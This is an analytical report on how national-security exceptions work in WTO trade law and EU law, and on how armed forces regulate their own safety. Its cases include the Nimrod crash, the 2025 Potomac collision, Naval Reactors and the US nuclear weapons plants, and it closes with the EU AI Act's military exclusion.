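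Boklan and Bahri (2020), in *The First WTO's Ruling on National Security Exception*, see mixing objective and subjective tests as a way to balance security and trade. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, are more critical because panels focus on when a state may act and much less on what it does. During a war, panels would accept almost any restriction connected with the enemy. A state that builds up an arms supplier before a war fails under subparagraph (iii), however sensible its plan, unless tension is already high. It would have to rely on subparagraph (ii), and none of these rulings was decided on that ground.

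### Saudi Arabia and the United States

The next ruling concerned television piracy. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing Saudi viewers the sports channels of beIN, a Qatari company. Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which has a security exception in the same words.

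In June 2020 the panel accepted that the break in relations was an emergency. It found that Saudi Arabia could plausibly protect its security by stopping beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, as it had in practice done, because the government wanted to end all dealings with Qatar. But the panel could see no connection between any security interest and the Saudi failure to prosecute the pirates. The piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries, including European football leagues. So the plausibility test is weak, but a state can fail it. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two governments later ended the dispute before members had adopted the report. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions*, the report therefore has no formal legal status, although later panels may still learn from it.

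In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, saying that imports threatened national security. His defence secretary, James Mattis, had told the Commerce Department that the military needed only about 3 percent of American output of each metal. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the World Trade Organization, and the United States defended the tariffs by pointing to a worldwide glut of steelmaking capacity. In December 2022 the panels rejected that defence at the first step, finding that the glut was not an emergency because an emergency must be at least comparable in gravity to a war in its effect on international relations.

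Another panel ruled against the United States the same month. After Beijing imposed a security law on Hong Kong in 2020, Washington required goods from the territory to carry the label "China". The journal note *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* records that Hong Kong's complaint also involved the WTO's rules on technical barriers, but the panel decided the case under the GATT. The panel accepted that the United States and others were seriously concerned about events in Hong Kong, but found that relations had not come close to breaking down.

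These two standards sound stricter than the "heightened tension or crisis" test in the Russian case. They make it harder to pass off industrial policy as defence. They also make it hard to justify measures against a slow-moving danger such as dependence on a rival's factories, which may be serious long before anyone would call it an emergency.

| Ruling | Emergency? | Plausible link to security? | What happened next |
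|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, transit (2019) | Yes | Yes | Members adopted the report |
| Saudi Arabia, piracy (2020) | Yes | Yes for the lawyers, no for the failure to prosecute | Appeal, then the parties ended the case |
| United States, metals (2022) | No | Not reached | Appeal that nobody can hear |
| United States, Hong Kong labels (2022) | No | Not reached | Appeal that nobody can hear |

### Appeals that nobody hears

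The United States rejected the 2022 rulings and appealed in January 2023. Normally a panel report takes effect when WTO members adopt it, which happens almost automatically unless one side appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three of its seven members to hear a case. Successive American administrations blocked new appointments, saying that the body had exceeded its powers, and since December 2019 it has had too few members to sit. An appeal now stays pending indefinitely, so WTO members cannot adopt the report and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

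The WTO's legal director said there had been 25 such "appeals into the void" by September 2026, four of them in the past year (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). He also said that many countries choose not to appeal so that rulings can take effect. China and the EU belong to a group that has agreed to use arbitration for appeals in disputes among its members. The United States has not joined.

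China answered the American metal tariffs with tariffs of its own, without waiting for a ruling. In 2023 a panel found that China's tariffs also broke the rules. Like the United States, China appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, so neither the ruling against China's tariffs nor the one against the American tariffs has legal force. In June 2025 President Trump raised the American steel and aluminium tariffs to 50 percent.

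### The American proposal

Kanth (2024), in *WTO*, reports that in December 2024 the Biden administration told members that litigating essential security dragged the organization into political debates. It proposed an authoritative interpretation that would make the US reading of the exception official, and compensation for affected countries. Under the terms that Third World Network quotes, an affected country would not challenge the security claim, and the country invoking it would not contest that the other had lost trade. An arbitrator would then determine the size of the loss. WTO lawyers call this a non-violation claim, because the complainant seeks redress without alleging that anyone broke a rule.

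Suppose one country imposes a security tariff on another's steel, and its imports of that steel fall from $1 billion a year to $600 million. The arbitrator might put the loss at $400 million, and the exporter could then raise its own tariffs enough to cut its imports from the first country by the same amount. The first country would keep its tariff without having to defend it, but would lose exports in return. This is close to the penalty that Rosendorff and Milner think a good escape clause needs. The arrangement would help small countries less, because their retaliation barely hurts a large economy. It also suits tariffs better than export controls, since a country that can't buy something doesn't directly lose exports.

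The Trump administration's proposal of March 2026 limits review further and is less clear about compensation. Each WTO member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the three circumstances existed, and a panel would only "note the invocation". *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, quotes the text and asks whether the administration still accepts non-violation claims as the remedy.

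The proposal also argues that many bilateral and regional agreements reflect the same understanding. Some do, but their wording differs from the GATT's in ways that tend to undercut the argument. For example, the security clause in the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru lacks the GATT's three subparagraphs, and a footnote requires a tribunal to find that the exception applies once a party has invoked it. The GATT has no such footnote. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, also concludes from state practice and earlier disputes that Article XXI is not entirely self-judging.

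Other international cases also suggest that the words "it considers" in a security clause reduce outside review without abolishing it. In cases about Nicaragua and Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice applied security clauses that lacked those words, and it judged for itself whether the American measures were necessary. In 2008 it ruled on a self-judging clause that France had used to refuse to send Djibouti a judicial file. The Court held that France still had to act in good faith, and found that it had broken a separate duty to give reasons.

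The American interpretation has little chance of adoption. It would need the votes of three-quarters of the members, or 125 of 166, and the WTO prefers to act by consensus. The ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026 did not even adopt a work programme for reform, according to IEP Bocconi's *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*. The conference's chair said that talks on dispute settlement would advance "when conditions are ripe", Third World Network reported. In October the General Council, which runs the organization between conferences, also reached no decisions on reform (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

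The talks now run on four tracks: decision-making, foundational issues, development and the "level playing field", which covers subsidies and similar matters (WTO, 2026). Dispute settlement is on a separate track. *WTO REFORM* (Trade β Blog, 2026) reports that members agreed in September that they needed to relearn the history of the dispute system. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

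The most important security measures of the decade, American controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, have apparently not been ruled on, although China complained about them in December 2022. The United States would probably argue that no panel can review the matter, and that subparagraph (ii) covers the controls because chips sold to Chinese companies indirectly supply the Chinese armed forces. The drafters added "directly or indirectly" only in August 1947, and an army indirectly uses almost everything. The panel in Russia's case said that the link between a measure and military supply is an objective matter, so a future panel could at least test it. China may not want a strict ruling, though. It argued in that same case that states have wide discretion to identify their security interests, and it has since put its own export controls on rare earths.

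### Security as a reason for a different safety standard

Product safety standards fall mainly under a different WTO treaty from tariffs and export bans, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Article 2.4 of that agreement requires members to use international standards, except where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Article 2.2 lists such aims, with national security first, ahead of human health and safety. For example, a government that fears espionage might require every router sold in the country to pass its own encryption test instead of an international one. It would be departing from the common standard, but for a reason the treaty lists.

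On paper, this claim is easier to review than one under the GATT. Article 2.2 omits the GATT's phrase "which it considers" and requires that a rule be no more trade-restrictive than necessary, so a panel could ask whether the international test, or a milder national one, would have been enough. In practice, the burden of proof makes a challenge difficult. In a 2002 dispute over the labelling of sardines, the Appellate Body held that the complaining country must prove that the international standard is effective and appropriate for the other side's aim. That is manageable for a food label but much harder if the aim is to stop an attack that the government won't describe, and Article 10.8.3 lets a state withhold information when it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

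Two other clauses widen the gap. A government normally has to publish a draft rule and give others time to comment, but Article 2.10 lets it skip this when urgent problems of safety, health, the environment or national security arise, if it notifies the rule afterwards. Article 1.4 excludes from the treaty the specifications that government bodies write for their own purchases, so an army can demand whatever it likes of the radios it buys.

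Governments rarely give national security as the reason for a technical rule. The WTO receives roughly 4,000 notifications of new or amended technical rules a year, and most of them list aims such as health, safety and consumer protection. The stated aims are only a rough measure of governments' reasons, since a ministry worried about espionage may describe its rule as consumer protection. No WTO panel has yet had to decide whether a security aim justified a departure from an international standard.

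Questioning by other governments has had some effect. The committee that oversees the agreement meets several times a year, and members use it to challenge one another's rules. In 2015 the United States and the EU objected there to Chinese rules that required banks to buy "secure and controllable" technology and that foreign suppliers expected to shut them out. China suspended the rules within weeks, without anyone having to prove in a legal case that its security claim was false. The objections were part of a wider diplomatic and industry campaign, so the suspension can't be credited to the committee alone.

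### The European Court of Justice

Article 346 of the EU's main treaty looks as self-judging as the GATT. A member state may take "such measures as it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests connected with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. The measures must not distort competition in products that are not specifically military. A 1958 list sets out the weapons the clause covers.

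The EU's Court of Justice has nevertheless put the burden of proof on the state. Spain exempted arms imports from value added tax, arguing that this kept its armed forces effective. The Court ruled against Spain in 1999, finding the exemption unnecessary because almost all of the tax revenue would have gone back into Spain's own budget. A WTO panel using the Russian test would have let Spain decide whether the exemption was necessary.

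In December 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled against Denmark, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy and Sweden, which had not paid the EU budget the customs duties on their military imports. Some of them argued that customs paperwork would reveal military secrets. The Court answered that customs officials are bound by secrecy, and that a government cannot avoid its share of the common costs just because paying would make weapons more expensive. By then the dispute concerned only past years, because an EU regulation agreed by the member states has suspended the duties on many weapons for all of them since 2003.

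The Court has also ruled on goods with both military and civil uses. Italy had for years bought Agusta helicopters for its fire brigade, coastguard and forestry service without inviting other bids. It argued that the armed forces might need them too, but in 2008 the Court held that a possible military use did not justify this. In 2012 the Court considered a turntable that the Finnish armed forces had bought for electronic warfare tests. Such equipment has civil versions, and the Court said that it counts as specifically military only if it was designed, developed or substantially modified for military use, so an army's intention to use an ordinary product is not sufficient.

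EU law still covers some national security matters, even though the treaties make national security each member's sole responsibility. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when governments ordered telephone companies to keep customers' data for the intelligence services, because the order regulated private firms. In 2021 it ruled on a Slovenian sergeant's claim for overtime on guard duty. It held that the EU's limits on working hours, which are health and safety rules, do not apply to soldiers during operations, initial training and certain other activities, but can otherwise apply in barracks as they do elsewhere. The same Court will hear any dispute over the limits of the AI Act's exclusion for defence and national security.

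Article 348 also partly addresses the secrecy objection. It allows the Commission or any member state to accuse a government of abusing the defence clause, and the Court hears the case behind closed doors. A European government can therefore show judges classified facts in private, whereas Russia had to present its reasons to the WTO panel as a hypothetical. Governments may still be reluctant to share such facts with the Court.

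### Has review restrained anyone?

The WTO rulings have changed very little. Russia won and kept its restrictions. The United States lost, kept its tariffs and later doubled the steel rate. The effect of the Saudi ruling is less clear. The pirate broadcaster beoutQ had gone off the air in August 2019, ten months before the ruling, and the Gulf governments made peace in January 2021 for unrelated reasons. The ruling may have mattered indirectly. When it came out, the Premier League, whose matches beoutQ had pirated, was considering a Saudi-led bid for Newcastle United. The sale went through in October 2021 after Saudi Arabia lifted its ban on beIN.

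States also showed restraint long before any panel reviewed their security claims. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, says that for more than seven decades members invoked the security exceptions only for narrow purposes and in exceptional circumstances. The panel in Russia's case likewise observed that most uses of subparagraph (iii) had concerned armed conflict or acute crisis. Governments held back because they feared that others would copy them, and perhaps because nobody knew how a panel would rule. Security restrictions have multiplied since, but review is not to blame, because the American metal tariffs came a year before the first ruling.

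The American government argues that litigation over security is futile because no country will withdraw a measure it considers essential. Its own conduct fits this prediction, though it also blocked the appointments needed to enforce a ruling against it. The European record suggests the prediction is too general. Governments there have repeatedly lost cases over arms taxes, customs duties and helicopters, and have complied. In those cases, defeat meant losing some revenue or a favoured supplier, and no government had to give up a weapon or reveal a plan. The Commission can also bring a case on its own initiative and ask the Court to fine a state that ignores a judgment, so a losing government cannot simply wait.

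Even in the EU, courts review a national-security claim only when somebody brings a case. In 2009 the EU adopted special procurement rules for defence, with protections for classified information, so that governments would have less reason to rely on Article 346. In 2016 the Commission's evaluation found that governments were still spending a very large share of their defence procurement money outside those rules.

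## What happens to safety when armed forces regulate themselves?

Because courts and panels review so few national-security claims, safety in most exempt activities depends on rules that the armed forces write and enforce themselves. Defence ministries usually promise that these rules are as strict as the civil ones. That promise is hard to test because militaries publish so little, but four cases are publicly documented: a British surveillance aircraft, an American army helicopter, the US Navy's reactors and the American nuclear weapons plants. Investigations found serious failures in all of them except the Navy's reactors, which have one of the best safety records in the nuclear industry.

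### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft developed from an early jet airliner, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew had warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before it could land, killing all 14 people on board.

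Enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, according to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Investigators still had photographs and recording equipment, and concluded that fuel had probably escaped and caught fire on a hot-air duct beside a fuel tank. Engineers had extended the duct system in 1979 and hurriedly fitted refuelling equipment for the Falklands War in 1982. Together, these changes meant that escaping fuel could reach a surface hot enough to ignite it, and nobody dealt with the danger for more than twenty years.

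No civil authority had to approve those changes, but the Ministry of Defence's own rules required a safety case, a document that lists a system's hazards and gives the evidence that each is under control. The offshore oil industry uses the same method, so the military standard was respectable on paper. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the Nimrod's safety case with the ministry's project team between 2001 and 2005, and the defence research company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

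The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to review what had gone wrong, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*) and found that it had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified when it presented the work as complete. The project team accepted the work, and QinetiQ did not stop them. Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

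Haddon-Cave also blamed cost-cutting. In 2000 the ministry's logistics organisation had set out to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years, and repeated reorganisations had spread responsibility for airworthiness over so many posts that nobody clearly held it. The families' lawyers, Irwin Mitchell, took the main finding to be that the ministry had sacrificed safety to save money (*Report Criticises MoD*).

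The review was only partly independent. Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that it had no statutory powers, sat on ministry premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. He thinks its conclusions, and the fact that it named individuals, settle any doubt about its independence. That seems right, but it means the inquiry's quality depended heavily on the person the minister chose.

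### A regulator inside the ministry

In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told Parliament that he would create a military aviation authority and change how the ministry managed airworthiness (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Military Aviation Authority began work the following April. It writes the rules for military flying, approves aircraft designs and audits the units and companies that look after the aircraft. Previously, the people who ran and paid for an aircraft had also largely judged whether it was fit to fly, whereas the new authority had no aircraft to operate or fleet budget to protect.

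The ministry also created "duty holders", named senior officers who are personally accountable for the risk to life from each type of aircraft. A duty holder who thinks the risk is too high can stop the flying. This addressed the Nimrod problem, in which several people shared responsibility but none had enough to ground the aircraft.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority remains part of the Ministry of Defence, and since 2015 it has belonged to a Defence Safety Authority that also covers ships, land equipment and military nuclear work. Its limits became clear after two Tornado jets collided off the Scottish coast in July 2012, killing three airmen. The inquiry listed the lack of a collision warning system among the factors. The ministry had considered fitting one since the 1990s and had repeatedly put it off. An internal regulator can identify and publish a gap like that, but the ministry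 still decides whether to pay to fix it. Britain has too few fatal military accidents to measure how much difference the aviation authority has made.

Other European governments have gone further and copied the text of the civil rules. Since 2008, their military airworthiness authorities have worked through the European Defence Agency to write common requirements, known as EMARs, which are numbered like the EU's civil regulations. EMAR 21 covers the design and production of aircraft, EMAR 145 the organisations that maintain them, and EMAR 66 the licences of mechanics. A company that already maintains airliners therefore has little new to learn, and a government can more easily accept work done by another country's approved workshop.

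The European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs) give countries common rules but not common enforcement. They bind a country only as far as it adopts them in its own law, and its military authority then applies them. The EU's aviation safety agency inspects national civil authorities. Military authorities can assess one another before recognising each other's approvals, but no permanent body has the power to make them correct a fault. Australia adopted rules based on the EMARs in 2016, so at least one government outside Europe evidently finds them useful. Public evidence about their effect on accidents is lacking.

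### The collision over the Potomac

The Nimrod mainly endangered its own crew, but military flying can also endanger civilians. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American army helicopter flying down the Potomac River collided with an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. The helicopter pilot was taking an annual flying test with night-vision goggles.

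The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the collision because it involved an airliner. If two army helicopters had collided, the Army would normally have investigated itself. The board's chair, Homendy (2026), gave Congress its full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

The helicopter was following a charted route along the river's east bank, where the maximum altitude was 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to one of the runways. Army pilots believed that staying under 200 feet kept them clear of airliners, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation and runs air traffic control, had not designed the route to ensure that. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The board listed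 the FAA's placement of the route first in the probable cause, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

Much of the public argument has been about ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In lets other aircraft receive and display it. Since 2020, aircraft near major American airports have had to broadcast, but the rules exempt military aircraft on sensitive government missions. The Defense Department treated this flight's route as sensitive, so the helicopter did not have to broadcast. News reports, such as KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, have said that the helicopter flew without ADS-B because of security concerns.

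The board found, however, that the crew had selected the transponder mode that should have started the broadcast, although Army procedures told them not to change modes in flight. The transponder did not broadcast because its settings were wrong. There was no record of the helicopter broadcasting since technicians installed the device in April 2023, and inspectors found incorrect settings on several other helicopters in the same battalion. The Army had no recurring check that would have caught this. The exemption may have helped to hide the fault, since outside observers cannot distinguish a helicopter with a broken broadcast from one that is exempt.

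The board also concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. Radar was tracking the helicopter, and the airliner had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast. The airliner's older warning system alerted the crew 19 seconds before impact without indicating where to look, and it does not issue climb or descend instructions so close to the ground. In a simulation with ADS-B In, the first alert came 59 seconds before impact. The most important equipment gap was therefore in the civil rules. The board had recommended ADS-B In since 2008, and the FAA had declined to expand its requirements as recently as November 2024.

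### Near misses that nobody used

The FAA's records contained ample warning. Between January 2018 and February 2025, they showed 4,067 encounters in which airplanes and helicopters on two of the river routes came within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 within 500 feet. Another FAA system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 for possible risk, and reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or closing the route. They later asked for warnings on the helicopter charts, but the FAA refused because it used such markings only for hazards on the ground.

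The Army had much less information, largely through its own choices. It did not take part in the programme through which airlines and the FAA share safety data. It also did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, which could have revealed that pilots routinely flew above the route's maximum altitude. Defense Department policy required better safety monitoring, but an Army official testified that the requirement was unfunded. The brigade's pilots filed no operational hazard reports in the year before the accident. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, who could spend only half his time on flight safety.

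Interviewers found no fear of punishment among the pilots, so the lack of reports seems to have had other causes. The board did not identify those causes and recommended that the Army survey its pilots.

The airline's experience weakens the case that civil regulation would have prevented all this. It ran the safety management system that federal rules require and shared data with the FAA, but it did not notice the danger because it had no access to the radar records. The FAA had the records and did not act, though it is an awkward example of a civil regulator because one part of it runs air traffic control and another part oversees it. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 33 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army.

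The exemption and the Army's separate systems kept information from people who might have used it. Helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

### Congress and the exemption

Section 373 of the annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires military helicopters to signal their position within about 30 miles of Washington, but military leaders can waive this for national security reasons. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy objected in a letter that the text did not require ADS-B Out (AIN, 2025), and told reporters that it was "a safety whitewash" (Michigan Public, *NTSB warns that defense bill could undermine aviation safety changes*, 2025). The leaders of the armed services committees defended the section, saying that it would require safety technology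 and that a waiver needed outside consent (Bloomberg Government, *Lawmakers Spar Over Air Crash Safety Tech in Defense Bill*, 2025).

A stricter bill, the ROTOR Act, would have required ADS-B In for civil and military aircraft in busy airspace. The Senate passed it unanimously the same month. It then failed in the House by one vote after the Pentagon withdrew its support over the requirements for military aircraft, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The House passed its own version, the ALERT Act, which would require military crews to broadcast on non-sensitive missions.

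On 17 November 2026, almost 22 months after an army helicopter hit an airliner, senators announced a deal between the two chambers of Congress to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that the military provisions were still under negotiation.

Although the board found that the missing broadcast did not contribute, there is still a case for narrowing the exemption. A helicopter that does not broadcast will matter more once airliners carry ADS-B In, because that equipment works best when every aircraft transmits. The Pentagon can reasonably ask to keep some flights untracked, such as those carrying senior officials to secret sites. Secrecy is harder to justify for a routine flying test, and the Army's classification of this one depended on where it flew and landed.

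### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, is the best evidence that an exempt body can regulate itself well. At the end of 2024 it operated 97 reactors, about as many as the whole American civil power industry. It had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years, and its ships had travelled over 177 million miles on nuclear power, according to Naval Reactors (2025). No reactor accident in the programme is known to have harmed the public. The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, but it does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident.

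The programme has one director, usually a four-star admiral, who serves for eight years and holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department. The director sets and enforces safety standards for design, operation and disposal. The order that defines the job, reprinted by the legal publisher CounselStack, also gives the director a say in choosing and training the people who run the reactors. Most military programme managers move on within a few years, before the results of their decisions appear, but this director stays long enough to see many of them.

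Programme representatives work at the shipyards and report directly to the director's office, and examiners test each ship's crew regularly. When NASA (2003) compared its own organisation with the Navy's, it singled out the Navy programme's repeated training and how it turned lessons from operations into new design requirements. Managers also had to encourage disagreement and, if nobody objected to a proposal, make sure somebody examined it critically.

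These checks catch misconduct. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled 34 sailors for cheating on tests at a training site in South Carolina. Both cases show that staff will cheat or falsify records even in a well-run programme, which is a reason for examiners to inspect equipment as well as logs.

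Outsiders can check much less. Each year the programme publishes reports on radiation exposure, the environment and workplace safety, but its own staff write them and its director approves them. The latest include *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) and *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026). The civil nuclear regulator does not license the reactors, although the Navy has asked it for advice on new designs. Congress's audit office reviewed the programme's land sites and judged its practices adequate, which is useful support, but that review was in 1991.

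The claim that there has been no major accident is easier to believe than the detailed claims behind it. American nuclear ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries, and some host governments test the water, so a large release would be hard to hide. Smaller faults might not become public. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine *Houston* had been leaking slightly radioactive water for up to two years, including on visits to Japan. The amounts were tiny, but other countries learned of the leak only because the Navy told them.

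Exemption from civil regulation does not explain the programme's success, since other exempt programmes did much worse. In January 1961 a small reactor developed for the US Army exploded in Idaho and killed three servicemen. The Soviet navy, which also regulated itself, had several fatal accidents. Eight men died within weeks of a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961, and ten died in 1985 when the reactor of K-431 exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok.

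### The nuclear weapons plants

American nuclear weapons plants operated under the same atomic energy laws as the Navy's reactors, and for decades the government both ran the plants and judged their safety. The Hanford site in Washington state, which made plutonium from 1944 to the late 1980s, has 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste. The government knows or suspects that 67 of them have leaked, releasing about a million gallons in total. Official estimates put the cost of cleaning up Hanford and the other sites at more than $500 billion, much of it for damage done when the plants were free of outside control.

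The Energy Department, which took over the nuclear weapons plants in 1977, argued that its authority over nuclear matters exempted it from hazardous waste law. In 1984 a federal court in Tennessee rejected that argument in a case about a weapons plant at Oak Ridge. Inspectors from civil agencies could then enter the plants, and their findings led to prosecutions. The FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado in 1989, and the plant's contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

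Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by an Energy Department official, attributes this to growing concern about the protection of workers and the public. It describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the plants, and the board did not change that. The board's five members advise the secretary, and its engineers and resident inspectors at the sites write weekly reports, most of them public. According to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, the board has no regulatory authority, and the department must respond publicly to its recommendations but does not have to follow them.

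Congress excluded the Navy's reactors from the board's remit, so it covers the programme with the worse record only.

The board has had trouble keeping both its access and its members. In 2018 the Energy Department restricted its access to information and staff. Congress responded in the defence act for 2020 by strengthening the board's right to information, but the same act stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired. Presidents have been slow to nominate replacements, so this change can leave seats empty.

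The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) needs three members to act formally. It lost that quorum in October 2023 and again in February 2025, according to its *Press Releases*. Another member left in October 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs to October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review, citing the congressional audit office, reported that after a year without a quorum the board could offer only non-binding advice, not formal recommendations. That year ended in early 2026. In late January, ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says* (2026) still described a dwindling membership.

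The board's staff have kept working. In October 2025 the board reported to the department on safety at the Los Alamos plutonium facility (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*), and its senior officials can still require the department to report to them. But without a quorum, the board cannot issue recommendations that the secretary must publicly accept or reject, and those public answers were its main source of influence.

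It is uncertain how much the board improved safety. Most of the contamination dates from before 1988, but the plants also stopped making plutonium around then, and a 1992 law let states fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste rules. Either change could explain much of the improvement. The board also did not prevent an accident in February 2014, when a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, contaminating more than twenty workers and closing the site for almost three years.

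### What separated the good record from the bad

The table compares the cases on the points that inquiries raised most often. For the weapons plants, it describes the period before 1988.

| | Nimrod | Army helicopters near Washington | Navy reactors | Weapons plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked safety | The project team and a paid adviser | The Army | Programme inspectors outside the ship's command | The department that ran the plants |
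| Reporting | Hazards listed but left open | Systems existed, pilots hardly used them | Routine, with regular examinations | Limited, and much of it secret |
| Who was accountable | Several posts | Several organisations | One director for eight years | One secretary, also responsible for production |
| Cost or output pressure | Target to cut costs by 20 percent | No money for data monitoring | Less evident | Production of weapons came first |

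Having one accountable head was not enough, because the energy secretary had that role and was also responsible for producing weapons. The naval director is in a different position because other admirals decide where the ships go and how many are at sea. But he also designs and promotes the reactors he regulates, which the civil nuclear safety treaty would not allow for a power station. He is independent of the operators, but much less independent than a civil regulator.

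The Navy's reactors show that an organisation can have a good safety record without outside inspectors. Outsiders matter more for exposing a bad one. A barrister exposed the failings behind the Nimrod crash, a civil accident board exposed those around Washington, and courts and criminal investigators exposed many of those at the weapons plants. In each case the organisation responsible had missed or ignored earlier chances to find the problem.

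Reporting rules helped only when somebody used the reports. The Army had two systems for recording near misses but received no reports from the pilots concerned, and the FAA did little with the thousands of records it received. Cost pressure is the weakest of the four explanations because almost every public body is short of money, and investigators who look for budget cuts after a disaster will usually find some.

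The Navy has other advantages besides its organisation. Its crews live beside the reactors, so a fault threatens the people who would have to report it, whereas the leaks at Hanford threatened people years later and miles away. The Navy also needs foreign governments to let its ships into port, and a single serious accident could end that. This outside pressure does not come from safety law, and most exempt activities lack it.

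Four cases are too few to settle how far any of this applies elsewhere, and they are not a fair sample. Three are well documented because something went badly wrong and was investigated. An air force that maintains its transport aircraft well would not attract an inquiry, and neither would one whose near misses remain secret. The Navy's record is unusual for a military programme, so neither the failures nor the success can represent armed forces in general.

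The available accident statistics give only a poor comparison between military and civil regulation. A commission appointed by Congress counted 198 deaths in US military aviation accidents from 2013 to 2018, while one passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline in the same years. But the airlines did not practise combat or fly at low level at night, and disasters have also happened under civil regulation. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after the FAA had let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work.

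A fairer test would compare the same type of aircraft in civil and military use. Armed forces fly many versions of airliners and business jets on ordinary journeys. But the American services classify accidents partly by the cost of the damage, while civil investigators go by injuries and structural damage, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

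## How do AI rules treat military and national-security use?

Armed forces write most of their own safety rules for aircraft and reactors, and most governments that have drafted AI rules have left them the same freedom. The European Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations all exclude military AI in some form. The United States, which has no general federal AI law, has put its security agencies in charge of deciding which civilian models need government testing.

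### The exclusion in the AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far as" they are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether or not they have been modified and regardless of the type of entity involved. The exclusion extends to systems that are not sold or deployed in the EU if their output is used there only for those purposes.

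The word "exclusively" applies separately to selling and using. If a company sells the same face-recognition system to an army and an airport, it is not selling exclusively for defence, so it must comply with the Act as the seller. The army's use is exclusively military, so the army has no duties under the Act as a user.

The exclusion depends on the purpose of the AI use, whatever type of entity carries it out. A private contractor that analyses drone footage for a defence ministry is therefore outside the Act. A defence ministry that uses AI to rank applicants for civilian office jobs may be inside it, because recruitment is an ordinary civilian purpose. The ministry could argue that staffing the armed forces is a defence purpose, a term the Act does not define.

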